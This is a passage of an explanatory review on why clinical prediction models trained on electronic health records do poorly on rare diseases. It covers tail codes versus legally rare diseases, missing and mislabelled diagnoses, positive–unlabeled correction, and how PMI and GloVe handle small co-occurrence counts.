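# Why clinical prediction models do poorly on rare diseases, and what has been tried to correct it

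## Diagnosis codes, co-occurrence and the accuracy gap

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's medical record to estimate, for example, the diagnoses at the next visit, the drugs that suit the present condition, or the risk of death. Most of these models represent a disease using the records of people who have had it, particularly their other diagnoses, procedures and drugs. When a disease has few patients, the models have little data about it, and their predictions tend to be poor. Researchers have tried to compensate with medical classifications, written descriptions of diseases, and records of other diseases or from other hospitals.

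### Records, codes and the two usual tasks

The electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, procedures and medications. Hospital staff label each diagnosis with a code, usually from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In the tenth revision, E11 stands for type 2 diabetes and I10 for high blood pressure, and characters after the first three mark subtypes and complications. *S4CMDR* (Zhao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which describes a catalogue that helps researchers find hospitals with compatible records, lists other vocabularies in common use, including SNOMED CT and the Orphanet Rare Disease Ontology. These vocabularies differ in scope and level of detail, which causes the most difficulty with rare diseases because researchers often have to pool records from several hospitals to get enough patients.

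Much of the published work uses three American research datasets. MIMIC-III holds the records of more than 40,000 critical-care patients, MIMIC-IV is its larger successor, and eICU contains data from intensive-care units across the country.

*Unveiling Discrete Clues* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's two main tasks in a typical notation. A patient's history is a sequence of visits u₁, u₂, …, and each visit consists of diagnoses d, procedures p and medications m. Each of these is a "multi-hot" vector, a row of zeros and ones with one position for every code of that type in the dataset. With only four possible diseases, the vector [1, 0, 1, 0] means that the patient has the first and the third.

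- **Diagnosis prediction:** from the visits u₁ to uₜ, predict the diagnoses dₜ₊₁ of the next visit.
- **Medication recommendation:** from the same visits, plus the diagnoses and procedures of the next one, predict its medications mₜ₊₁.

In diagnosis prediction, the model has to pick out the rare disease from 4,017 diagnosis codes in the study's version of MIMIC-III, or 16,906 in MIMIC-IV. In medication recommendation, the diagnosis is already part of the input, and the model chooses among about 200 kinds of drug. The difficulty there is linking the disease to its treatment.

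### From shared patients to lists of numbers

Both tasks depend on co-occurrence, the appearance of two codes in the same visit or the same patient's history. The example here uses four invented patients and four diagnoses, the last of which is Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder that damages the kidneys and other organs.

| Patient | Type 2 diabetes | High blood pressure | Chronic kidney disease | Fabry disease |
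|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry in the co-occurrence matrix is the number of patients who have both diagnoses in a pair. Only patients A and B have both diabetes and high blood pressure, so the entry for that pair is 2. The diagonal holds the number of patients with each diagnosis. If X is the table above, the matrix is XᵀX.

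| | Type 2 diabetes | High blood pressure | Chronic kidney disease | Fabry disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fabry disease | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row now describes a disease by how often it occurs with other diagnoses. A program can compare two rows using cosine similarity, a common measure that, for counts like these, runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same proportions). Diabetes and high blood pressure score 0.97, while diabetes and Fabry disease score 0.24.

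Everything in the Fabry row comes from patient D. If D also had high blood pressure and a doctor had recorded it, the similarity between Fabry disease and high blood pressure would rise from 0.34 to 0.84, while the similarity between diabetes and high blood pressure would fall only from 0.97 to 0.91.

A real dataset has thousands of codes, so the rows are very long and mostly zeros. Models therefore use an embedding, a short list of numbers for each code, learned so that related codes get similar lists. One way to get embeddings is to factorise the matrix, which means finding short lists whose products reproduce the counts as closely as possible. Neural networks usually do not use the matrix. They start with random numbers for each code and adjust them, visit after visit, to reduce prediction error. The resulting embeddings still reflect co-occurrence, because the adjustments depend on which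 codes appear together in the training visits. Zhao and colleagues use 128 numbers per code for every model in their comparison.

### Two meanings of "rare"

Legal definitions of a rare disease are based on its prevalence in the whole population. The European Union's Regulation 141/2000, on medicines for rare diseases, sets the limit at five in 10,000 people and requires that the condition be life-threatening or chronically debilitating. The EU has just adopted a successor, Regulation 2026/2648. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, its publication date is 3 December 2026 and most of its provisions apply from December 2028. *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation*, a commentary on the proposal by the law firm CMS, describes the new rules on these medicines as more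 or less an update of the old ones.

According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US Orphan Drug Act covers diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 people in the country, or roughly six in 10,000 at today's population. The FDA estimates that there are more than 10,000 rare diseases and that together they affect over 30 million Americans, about one person in ten. *S4CMDR* gives a lower estimate of 6,000 to 8,000 diseases.

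Much of the machine-learning literature uses "rare disease" differently, often to mean a diagnosis code that few patients in one dataset have. A better name for this is a tail code, whether or not the disease is rare in the population. Many papers with "rare disease" in the title test only tail codes.

*Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU*, which presents a prediction method called KnowRare, labels a condition rare if fewer than one in 2,000 patients in the dataset have it. The European limit uses the same ratio, but applies it to the general population rather than to patients in an intensive-care database. KnowRare's threshold makes 383 of 587 conditions rare in MIMIC-III, and 192 of 303 in eICU. The examples from MIMIC-III include anemia under ICD-9 code 280, the code for iron deficiency, with 12 patients in a cohort of 38,360. Iron deficiency is very common in medicine, but it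 counts as rare here because each patient is counted only under a single primary diagnosis, and few people enter intensive care mainly because they lack iron. The MIMIC-III examples also include open wounds of the neck, and those from eICU include fractures of the base of the skull.

Whether a condition falls in the tail also depends on how finely the codes divide up disease. With full-length ICD-9 codes, only 22.2% of the conditions in MIMIC-III have more than ten samples. *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU* cuts the codes to their first three digits, which merges subtypes into broader categories and raises the share to 46.9% for the same patients.

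Conversely, a disease that meets every legal definition of rarity may not have a tail code in a specialist clinic's data, because the clinic may have hundreds of patients with it. Results on tail codes are still evidence of how scarce data affects a model, but they are weaker evidence about diseases such as Fabry, which doctors may also miss or record under another name.

### How skewed the records are

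Zhao and colleagues rank 19,438 disease codes in MIMIC-IV by number of occurrences. The most common fifth, about 3,888 codes, accounts for about 95% of recorded interactions, and the rarest fifth for about 0.2%. The average code in the top fifth therefore has about 475 times as many interactions as the average code in the bottom fifth.

*Unveiling Discrete Clues* is unclear about where it divides common diseases from rare ones. It defines common diseases as "diseases appearing in 20% or more cases" and treats the rest as rare. Taken literally, this would leave very few common diseases, because hardly any diagnosis appears in a fifth of all admissions. But the paper also invokes the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of the items make up most of the total. According to the preprint's appendix, a threshold that is too low leaves too few common diseases to train on, while a very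 high one leaves too few rare diseases to correct. On the literal reading, the effect would be the reverse, because a higher threshold would shrink the common group.

The threshold is most likely the share of codes, ranked by frequency, that count as common, although the appendix calls it the "rare ratio". On that reading, about 800 codes in the MIMIC-III data for diagnosis prediction are common and about 3,200 are rare. Because the rare group includes four fifths of all codes, it will contain many diseases that no health authority would call rare, and the experiments are best read as tests on infrequent codes rather than on rare diseases.

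### Accuracy by frequency group

Zhao and colleagues measured the skew on MIMIC-IV, but they broke down diagnosis accuracy by disease frequency on the smaller MIMIC-III, with 6,164 patients and 9,693 visits. They divided the diseases into five groups, from the rarest 20% to the most frequent 20%, and compared four models on Acc@20, a score based on how well a model's 20 highest-ranked codes match the true diagnoses of the next visit.

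The rarest fifth did worst, and the paper describes the gap between it and the other four groups as significant. The scores appear only in a chart, on an axis from 0.20 to 0.40, so readers have to estimate the size of the gap by eye. The result is also based on little data. The test set was a fifth of the dataset, or roughly 1,200 patients, and the rarest codes can have appeared only a few times among them.

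However, accuracy was not highest for the most frequent fifth of codes. The authors suggest, but did not test, that very frequent codes carry little clinical meaning. Fever, for example, can point to many different underlying problems. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that accuracy does not depend only on the number of patients, because some codes are hard to predict however many examples there are.

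RAREMed, a method designed for patients with rare diseases, beat the other two existing methods on the rarest fifth and the middle fifth of diseases but lost accuracy on common ones. UDC, the paper's proposed method, adds text descriptions of diseases and gained most in the four less frequent groups.

For medication recommendation, the authors grouped patients instead of diseases, placing each patient according to the rarest disease in their record. Recommendations were worse for patients in the three rarer groups. The authors attribute this to fewer drugs co-occurring with those patients' diseases, which gives the models a weaker link from disease to treatment.

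They report a similar drop for five earlier models on MIMIC-IV. Both results use the Jaccard score, which is the number of drugs that appear in both the recommended and the actual list, divided by the number that appear in either. The axis for the five earlier models covers only 0.44 to 0.52, so their scores differ by a few hundredths between the most common and the rarest diseases. This loss is modest, but averaging over a patient's whole drug list may hide a worse failure on the one drug that a rare disease calls for.

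### Four measures of a prediction

A model can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Besides Acc@20 and Jaccard, four measures matter for rare diseases.

- **AUROC** is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect; some papers call it AUC.
- **AUPRC** is the area under the curve of precision against recall (the share of true cases that the model finds), and its chance level equals the prevalence, the share of cases with the outcome.
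- **Positive predictive value (PPV)**, also called precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.
- **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should turn out to have the disease.

A high AUROC alone is little evidence that a model performs well when cases are scarce. In Zhao and colleagues' MIMIC-IV diagnosis task, a plain Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has an AUROC of 0.959 but an AUPRC of 0.248 on the same predictions. *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU* warns for this reason that AUROC alone may mislead. It also found that two standard calibration corrections, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, brought no improvement for rare conditions in predicting readmission within 30 days or death in intensive care.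 The paper says this is probably because the corrections were tuned on patients with all conditions and then applied to those with rare ones.

Some 2026 models show no gap in AUROC between rare and common diseases, including the *TEDDY* model (Neeley, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on children's diagnosis histories. This does not necessarily contradict the MIMIC-III results, which use a different score. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by their risk of a single disease, while Acc@20 depends on whether a patient's diagnoses are among the 20 that the model ranks as most likely for that patient.

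Suppose a disease affects one patient in 10,000, and a model assigns a 1% risk to a patient who is about to be diagnosed with it. That is a hundred times the average risk, and if few other patients score as high, the AUROC for the disease will be close to perfect. But the model may give the same patient a 50% risk of high blood pressure and a risk of 5% or more for dozens of other common diagnoses. The rare disease then ranks outside the patient's top 20 and counts as a miss under Acc@20.

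## How rare diseases go missing or mislabelled in records

All the accuracy measures above assume that the recorded diagnosis is correct, but for rare diseases it often isn't. For example, suppose that Patient D, the invented patient with Fabry disease in the earlier table, has had burning pain in the hands and feet, a common early symptom, since the age of 10. A doctor recorded chronic kidney disease when D was 30, and a specialist diagnosed Fabry disease four years later.

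### Years without the diagnosis

Fabry disease is inherited, so D has had it since birth, but D's record contains no code for it until the age of 34. A model trained on such records to recognise the disease would treat D's earlier years, when recognising it would help D most, as an example of a patient without it.

Researchers can relabel the earlier records of patients who are eventually diagnosed. This works for inherited diseases, but it is harder for a disease that starts at an unknown date in adulthood, and it does nothing for patients who are never diagnosed.

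Models that forecast a patient's next diagnoses are trained to predict the first appearance of a diagnosis code. That label is correct by definition, but it marks when doctors recognised the disease, which may be after it began. When the TEDDY model of Neeley and colleagues gives a child a raised risk a year before the code appears, their evaluation cannot show whether the model is predicting a disease that has yet to start or detecting one the child already has.

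Patients with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* reports an average of 3.4 years from first symptoms to diagnosis among 7,909 patients in southern Italy; 46% waited more than a year. A 2026 review, *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, cites a study of 324 patients at six reference centres in Galicia, Spain, where the average was 4.8 years and about a third waited five years or more. Neeley and colleagues cite studies that put the average above six years. Such figures usually leave out people who are still undiagnosed.

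A delay in diagnosis of several years can be longer than the patient's whole record. The MIMIC-III patients in the diagnosis experiments described earlier averaged 1.6 visits each. In such a dataset, the record of someone like D could contain a code for kidney disease but none for its cause.

### Diseases without a code

Once a patient has a diagnosis, the hospital has to record it with a code. In the World Health Organization's version of ICD-10, Fabry disease shares the code E75.2 with Gaucher disease and several other disorders of fat metabolism. The American version, ICD-10-CM, is more detailed and gives Fabry disease its own code, E75.21. Many rare diseases have no code of their own in either version.

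Most figures on how many rare diseases have their own code come from Orphanet, a European reference database that gives each rare disease a number called an ORPHAcode. *Rare diseases in ICD11* reports that Orphanet listed 6,954 rare conditions in January 2015, of which only 355, about 5%, had a unique code in ICD-10. Another 162 corresponded to a specific set of codes. A few months earlier, *How to code rare diseases with international terminologies?* (Rath, Bellet and colleagues, 2014) reported that 466 rare diseases had a specific code in ICD-10 and 2,883 had one in SNOMED CT, the larger clinical vocabulary.

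*RDMA* (Wu, Sun and Cross, 2025) reports that more than half of ORPHAcodes lack a direct ICD mapping, while *The interoperability between the Spanish version of the International Classification of Diseases* found an equivalent for 5,664 of 5,775 ORPHAcodes (98%). The figures probably differ because the papers count matches differently. Nearly every rare disease can be recorded under some ICD-10 code, but few have a code of their own. The 5,664 Spanish matches share only 1,700 codes, an average of more than three rare diseases per code, even though Spain's classification derives from the detailed American one.

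*ORPHAcodes use for the coding of rare diseases* is more useful for judging training data because it examines the codes that health services used in the Czech Republic, Malta, Romania, Spain and the Veneto region of Italy. Of 2,576 ORPHAcodes in use, 10% matched an ICD-10 code exactly and 83% were more precise than the nearest one. These percentages are of codes rather than patients, so if the rare diseases with their own ICD-10 code tend to be the more common ones, the share of patients with an exact code will be higher than 10%.

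Sometimes the nearest code for a rare disease belongs to a common one. *Impact of single and combined rare diseases on adult inpatient outcomes* used Orphanet's data to look for rare diseases among hospital patients, and the "rare" code that appeared most often was E11.9. Orphanet's data linked this code to maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY), an inherited form of diabetes, but E11.9 officially means type 2 diabetes without complications. Relying on that link would count a large group of patients with ordinary type 2 diabetes as having a rare disease. If a hospital does file a patient with MODY under E11.9, a model that reads only codes can't distinguish that patient from those with type 2 diabetes.

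A diagnosis missing from a patient's ICD codes may still be in the doctors' notes. *Ontology-driven and weakly supervised rare disease identification from clinical notes* (Dong, Suárez-Paniagua and colleagues, 2023) used a text-mining program to search 59,652 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For 453 of 466 rare diseases, the program found at least one possible case that the codes had missed.

Not all of these possible cases were real. Five researchers checked 1,428 hospital stays that the program had flagged for ten of the diseases. For six diseases, roughly 70% to over 90% of the flagged cases were real. Rheumatic fever had the highest share. The codes had missed it because it is usually a childhood illness, so there was no reason to code it during an adult's hospital stay. For retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease, only 8% were real, because the program misread the abbreviation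 "RP". For an inherited form of iron-deficiency anemia, none were real, because the medical thesaurus behind the program wrongly listed "microcytic anaemia", a general term, as a synonym.

Language models still miss and mislabel rare diseases. Wu and colleagues' RDMA system uses a language model to look up abbreviations and check each candidate against the context. On annotated MIMIC-III notes, 46% of the Orphanet codes it assigned were correct, and it found 62% of those present. The human annotations also had to be corrected. For example, earlier annotators had read "NPH", a type of insulin, as the brain condition normal pressure hydrocephalus.

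### Codes for diseases the patient does not have

Before a patient is diagnosed with a rare disease, doctors may suspect other rare diseases and order tests for them. A code entered to justify a test can stay in the record after the result comes back negative, and the patient will then be a false case of that disease in a model's training data.

Codes left in the records of patients who turned out not to have a disease do more damage when true cases are few. Suppose ten patients in a dataset have a disease and all ten have its code. Doctors also test 200 patients who turn out not to have it, and ten of them (5%) keep the code. Now 20 patients have the code but only half of them have the disease, so the code's positive predictive value is 50%. With 1,000 true cases, the same ten errors would lower it only to 99%.

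A common safeguard is to require a diagnosis code twice. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Curiosity models, which the American records company Epic trained on the histories of 118 million patients. To test whether the models could distinguish similar diseases of the liver and pancreas, or of the joints and connective tissue, the researchers included only patients with an eligible code at two separate encounters. They say this was to screen out codes from tests done to rule a disease out. For predicting new chronic diseases, they required the code at either two outpatient visits or one emergency visit or hospital admission.

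These rules apply only to the evaluation. The paper describes no such filter on the training data, where a single code for a suspected diagnosis that was later dropped looks the same as a code for a confirmed one. Requiring two codes also excludes patients who do have the disease but were seen once and then went to a specialist elsewhere. Losing even a few patients matters when a disease has 20 in the dataset.

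### Codes that developers shorten or drop

Suppose that D's record now holds the correct American code, E75.21. What a model receives depends on how its developers prepared the data.

TEDDY uses 1,841 diagnosis codes because Neeley and colleagues dropped everything after the decimal point in each ICD-10 code. The code for Fabry disease, E75.21, becomes E75, a category that also includes Gaucher disease and Tay-Sachs disease. A model trained this way can predict that a child will get some diagnosis in E75, but not which one.

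The same problem affects Rett syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development that is the example in the paper's opening figure. Its code, F84.2, becomes F84 without the decimal, and F84 also covers autism, which is far more common. Rett syndrome therefore cannot be counted separately among the 225 "rare conditions" in TEDDY's results, which are three-character categories recorded in fewer than 5 in 10,000 of the hospital's children. Some of these categories may correspond to a single rare disease, others to a group of them.

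The 2025 version of Curiosity keeps more detail by retaining the full ICD-10-CM code for each diagnosis. It splits the code into up to three tokens, the units that the model reads: the first three characters, then the fourth and fifth, then the sixth and seventh. D's diagnosis becomes "E75" followed by "21". Because different diseases share the same endings, 2,429 tokens can represent tens of thousands of codes. But the model has to learn what "21" means after "E75" from the few patients with Fabry disease.

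The newer model, which Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity-0826-4B*, describe, appears to treat diagnoses in the same way. The paper gives no frequency cut-off for them and says that anything it does not discuss is unchanged. It does set cut-offs for other kinds of data:

| Type of data | Minimum count | What happens below it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 10,000 | The model does not see the procedure |
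| Medication attributes (such as dose and route) | 10,000 | The drug stays, but the attribute is blank |
| Laboratory tests with numerical results | 400,000 | The model does not see the test |
| Laboratory tests with other results | 22,000 | The model does not see the test |

The procedure rule is less strict than its predecessor and includes less frequent treatments, such as stem cell transplants. The laboratory thresholds keep about 99.2% of all test results, but the remaining 0.8% may include the tests that matter for a rare disease. Among the dataset's 191 million patients, about 1,900 would have a disease that affects one person in 100,000. If only these patients had a particular test, ten times each, there would be 19,000 results, too few for either laboratory threshold. In practice, many people without the disease also get the diagnostic tests for it, so some of these tests will have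 enough results to be kept.

A minimum-frequency cut-off would remove far more of the diagnosis codes in a smaller dataset. *CoLa-ICD* (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026) sorts the ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV by frequency. Of 25,945 codes, only 480 occur more than 500 times, and 19,532 occur ten times or fewer. Dropping those 19,532 would remove three quarters of the codes.

The paper is mainly about software that automatically assigns codes to discharge summaries. Such software could itself cause diagnoses to go missing from records. Performance was measured by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The best system scored 0.66 on the most frequent codes and 0.20 on codes that occurred ten times or fewer.

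### What missing diagnoses cost a model

What a record leaves out is hard to measure because doctors usually test only the patients they suspect of being ill. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for three common conditions by using blood tests from UK Biobank, a research study of about 500,000 volunteers. The study tested participants when they enrolled between 2006 and 2010, whether or not a doctor saw any need. The analysis covers the 186,449 participants with at least a year of continuous primary-care records before enrolment.

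The study counted a participant as in the disease range if a blood result passed a standard threshold: a marker of long-term blood sugar for diabetes, two separate estimates of kidney function for chronic kidney disease, and hemoglobin for anemia. It then checked the records for any earlier sign of the condition, including self-reported diagnoses and, for diabetes and anemia, relevant drugs.

| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anemia |
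|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Of these, no earlier record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Unrecorded participants who got a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Fewer cases found by a model trained on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

Some of the unrecorded participants were not ill. One abnormal blood test does not establish a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide that a slightly low hemoglobin needs no code. Among still-unrecorded participants who were retested a few years later, only 26% of those with an earlier anemia-range result were still in that range. But judgment about mild cases explains only part of the missing records. Even among initially unrecorded participants whose hemoglobin was at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, only 54% had a record five years later.

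Diagnosis codes often first appeared after the disease had begun. Among people first recorded as having diabetes in the year after enrollment, 48% already had test results in the diabetes range when they enrolled. A model that appeared to predict those diagnoses would have been detecting existing disease.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in case finding, which means choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. Jeong and colleagues trained models on the same information from before enrollment to predict either recorded diagnoses or blood results. Each model then ranked held-out participants with no record of the condition, and the researchers counted how many of the top 10% had blood results in the disease range. The figures are for gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. For anemia, it took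 11 tests to find one case using the model trained on blood results, compared with 15 using the model trained on diagnoses and 33 when testing at random.

The labels account for only part of the 23% to 29% gap, because the two models were also trained on different groups. The model trained on blood results used only people without a recorded diagnosis, the group in which it would be applied, while the model trained on diagnoses used everyone. A fairer test compares two models trained on the same people, one using recorded diagnoses alone as labels and the other adding abnormal blood results. In that comparison, the model trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases.

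The choice of label also changed who the models found. Among non-white participants with no recorded diabetes diagnosis, the model trained on blood results found 89% of those in the diabetes range, while the model trained on diagnoses found 32%. However, the model trained on blood results selected 74% of that whole group for testing, and only about 3% of those selected were in the range.

Checking a model against later diagnoses can hide the problem. One of the anemia models was trained to predict who would get a diagnosis within five years. Of the four gradient-boosting models compared, it was the worst at identifying people with low hemoglobin at enrollment. But it was also the best at predicting later anemia diagnoses, so a developer with only the records would have chosen it.

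The same mechanism very likely affects rare diseases, but the percentages do not carry over, because the study measured three common conditions that a routine blood test can reveal. A record of Fabry disease depends on a doctor suspecting it, a referral and a specialised test, so patients can be missed at more points than with diabetes. The long diagnostic delays fit this explanation, but it is still partly guesswork, because no study cited here has tested a whole population for a rare disease and compared the results with the records.

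The remedy works less well for rare diseases. A disease that affects one person in 10,000 would have about 19 cases among the 186,449 participants, too few to train a model on even if every one were known. Even for kidney disease, with about 500 unrecorded cases to learn from, a simpler model, logistic regression, did worse with 512 columns of past codes than without them.

Unrecorded cases also distort the evaluation of a rare-disease model. Suppose a model flags 20 patients. Eight of them have the disease, but only three of those have a diagnosis code for it. The measured positive predictive value is 15%, while the true value is 40%. Codes that remain in the record after a test rules out the disease have the opposite effect and inflate the measured value.

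### Correcting for unrecorded cases

Positive–unlabeled learning is a family of methods for data in which a label means "yes" but the absence of a label means "unknown". For each patient, let x be the information in the record, g(x) the probability that the patient has the code, p(x) the probability that the patient has the disease, and c(x) the probability that a patient with the disease has the code. If nobody has the code without the disease, then

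g(x) = c(x) × p(x).

A model trained on codes estimates g, but a doctor wants p. The standard method, which Jeong and colleagues trace to a 2008 paper by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto, assumes that c is the same for everyone. Recorded cases are then a random sample of all cases, and dividing g by c gives p. If 40% of cases have a code and the model gives a patient a 2% chance of having one, the chance of disease is 5%. For a patient known to have no code, the chance of disease is

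g(1 − c) / (c(1 − g)),

which in this example is 3.1%.

With a constant c, the correction raises every patient's estimated risk but leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot improve the choice of whom to test. If c varies between patients, the order can change. Suppose neither patient E nor patient F has a code for the disease. If E had the disease, doctors would probably have recorded it, because E sees specialists often, but they would be less likely to have recorded it in F, who rarely sees a doctor.

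| | Estimated chance of a code (g) | Chance that a case has a code (c) | Chance of disease, given no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient E | 4% | 80% | 1% |
| Patient F | 2% | 10% | 18% |

A model trained on codes ranks E above F, although F is far more likely to have the disease.

The UK Biobank data contradict the assumption that c is constant. Jeong and colleagues used information from before enrollment, such as age and recent contact with primary care, to predict which participants with test results in the disease range already had a record, then split them into ten groups by this prediction. For diabetes, 20% of the lowest group had a record, compared with 98% of the highest. Among unrecorded participants with anemia-range results, those in the most deprived areas were 11 percentage points more likely to get a record within five years than those in the least deprived areas, and non-white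 participants were 14 points more likely to get one than white participants. Differences in severity did not explain these gaps.

Replacing the constant with an estimate of c(x) helped. The corrected models found more cases of kidney disease and anemia than the uncorrected ones, and the corrected logistic regression models also found more cases of diabetes. Models trained directly on the blood results did as well or better.

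But estimating c(x) required those results. A low g may mean that the disease is unlikely or that doctors seldom record it in such patients, and telling which from records alone requires further assumptions. For rare diseases, codes left over from negative tests also break the formula's other condition, that nobody has the code without the disease. Checking a random sample of patients would address both problems, but a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one case of a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

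## Why a few shared diagnoses give a poor disease representation

Even if doctors diagnosed every disease promptly and hospitals coded every diagnosis correctly, a model would still learn little about a disease with only 20 patients, because with so few people it is hard to tell the disease's real features from coincidences.

### Comparing a count with chance

Raw co-occurrence counts favour common codes. High blood pressure shares patients with almost every disease simply because so many people have it. Language researchers had the same problem with words such as "the" and "and", and medical researchers borrowed their solutions.

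The best known is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares a count with what chance would produce. If nᵢⱼ patients have both code i and code j, nᵢ and nⱼ patients have each code, and the dataset has N patients in all, then

PMI(i, j) = log [ nᵢⱼ / (nᵢ × nⱼ / N) ].

The denominator is the number of patients who would be expected to have both codes if the codes were unrelated. A PMI of 0 means the codes appear together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often. With natural logarithms, a PMI of 1.1 means they appear together about three times as often as expected by chance.

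In the earlier table of four invented patients, diabetes and high blood pressure occur together in two patients, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. Kidney disease and Fabry disease occur together in one, compared with 0.75 expected by chance. Both pairs have a ratio of observed to expected patients of 1.33 and a PMI of 0.29, although the Fabry figure depends entirely on patient D. PMI measures how strong an association looks, but not how many patients it is based on.

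Pairs with no shared patients cause a different problem, because their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* describes three ways around this. One is to add a small fake count to every pair. Another is to set the PMI of unseen pairs to 0, but this gives inconsistent results. Suppose two codes each appear in 50,000 of a million patients, so that chance predicts 2,500 shared patients. If they share one, their PMI is −7.8, strong evidence that they rarely go together. If they share none, the evidence is stronger still, but their PMI is set to 0, the value for unrelated codes.

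The third option, positive PMI, also replaces every negative value with 0. A variant is still used in *Automated Hierarchical Graph Construction for Multi-source Electronic Health Records* (2025), which counts codes that appear within 30 days of each other, converts the counts to positive PMI and factorises the result into embeddings.

### Twenty patients against 50,000

Suppose a dataset of a million patients includes 20 with disease A and 50,000 (5%) with a code for some symptom, such as fatigue. If the two are unrelated, an average of one patient with disease A will have the code. If the code is three times as common in disease A, the average is three, but the count in any one dataset can easily differ. The probabilities below come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance that a given number of the 20 patients have the code.

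| Patients with both | Probability if unrelated | Probability if three times as common | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4% | −∞ |
| 1 | 38% | 14% | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 23% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6% | 24% | 1.10 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 35% | 1.39 or more |

About 18% of the time, the real association produces a count of 0 or 1 and would go unnoticed. An unrelated code of the same frequency reaches 3 or more about 7.5% of the time. That risk is small for one code, but a dataset has many. If 10 codes of this frequency are truly three times as common in disease A and 200 are unrelated to it, about six of the 10 and 15 of the 200 will reach 3 or more.

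A disease with 50,000 patients does not have this problem. By chance alone, 2,500 of them would have the same symptom, and that count would typically vary by about 49, or 2%. A real threefold association would give about 7,500, far outside the range of chance variation.

Coincidences with rarer codes look even more convincing. Suppose the dataset also has 5,000 codes unrelated to disease A, each appearing in one patient in 1,000. Each code would share only 0.02 patients with disease A on average by chance, but with 5,000 codes, about 100 will share a patient with it. Positive PMI keeps all of these, and each has an apparent fiftyfold association and a PMI of 3.9, compared with 1.1 for the real symptom when its count is exactly 3.

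Researchers who look for drug side effects face the same kind of coincidence. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing. This lowers the ratio for the coincidences above from 50 to 2.9, but it also lowers the ratio for the real symptom from 3 to 2.3, so the coincidences still rank higher. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a more elaborate method, the Gamma Poisson Shrinker, which pulls ratios based on few cases towards values typical of the whole table.

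The antifungal study also calculates a lower confidence limit for the logarithm of the ratio. By the study's formula, when chance predicts one shared patient, this limit is above zero only if there are at least five. An unrelated code reaches five about 0.3% of the time, but the real symptom does so only 17% of the time. For disease A, keeping only the codes whose limit is above zero would remove nearly all the coincidences and most of the real associations.

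### How GloVe treats small counts

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, took a different approach, which was to give small counts less weight. They designed GloVe for words, but it works on medical codes in the same way. It looks for the embeddings that minimise

J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · vⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

Here Xᵢⱼ is the co-occurrence count. Each code has two embeddings, w and v, and wᵢ · vⱼ is their dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The single numbers aᵢ and bⱼ allow for how common each code is. The part in brackets is therefore the error in reproducing the logarithm of the count, and f decides how much that error matters:

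f(x) = (x / 100)^0.75 if x is below 100, and 1 otherwise.

GloVe gives a weight of 0.03 to a pair that occurs together once, 0.07 to a pair that does so three times, and 1 to a pair that does so 100 times or more. It gives no weight to pairs that never occur together, so it learns nothing from them. Pennington and colleagues report that zeros make up 75% to 95% of the entries in tables of word co-occurrences. The share is higher for a rare disease. If each of disease A's 20 patients has 25 other codes, disease A's row has nonzero counts for at most 500 of the 19,438 disease codes that Zhao and colleagues counted in MIMIC-IV, which leaves at least 97% of the row empty.

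The weighting mainly protects the embeddings of common codes. A chance overlap with disease A hardly affects the embedding of high blood pressure, which also has to fit thousands of larger counts. Disease A's embedding has only small counts to fit, and only their relative weights matter, because multiplying all the weights in its row by the same factor would leave the best-fitting embedding unchanged. A real association with a count of 3 has little more than twice the weight of a coincidence with a count of 1, and there may be 100 such coincidences.

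For the rarest diseases, there may be fewer counts than numbers in the embedding. *KEEP* (Elhussein, Meddeb and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 numbers per code. If a disease has five patients, each with ten other codes, at most 50 of its counts are above zero. An embedding of 100 numbers can usually reproduce all of them exactly, including those that arose by chance.

The cutoff of 100 is only a convention. Elhussein and colleagues set the cutoff at the 75th percentile of the counts. They also add a term to the objective that keeps each embedding close to one derived from a disease hierarchy.

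### Embeddings that training barely changes

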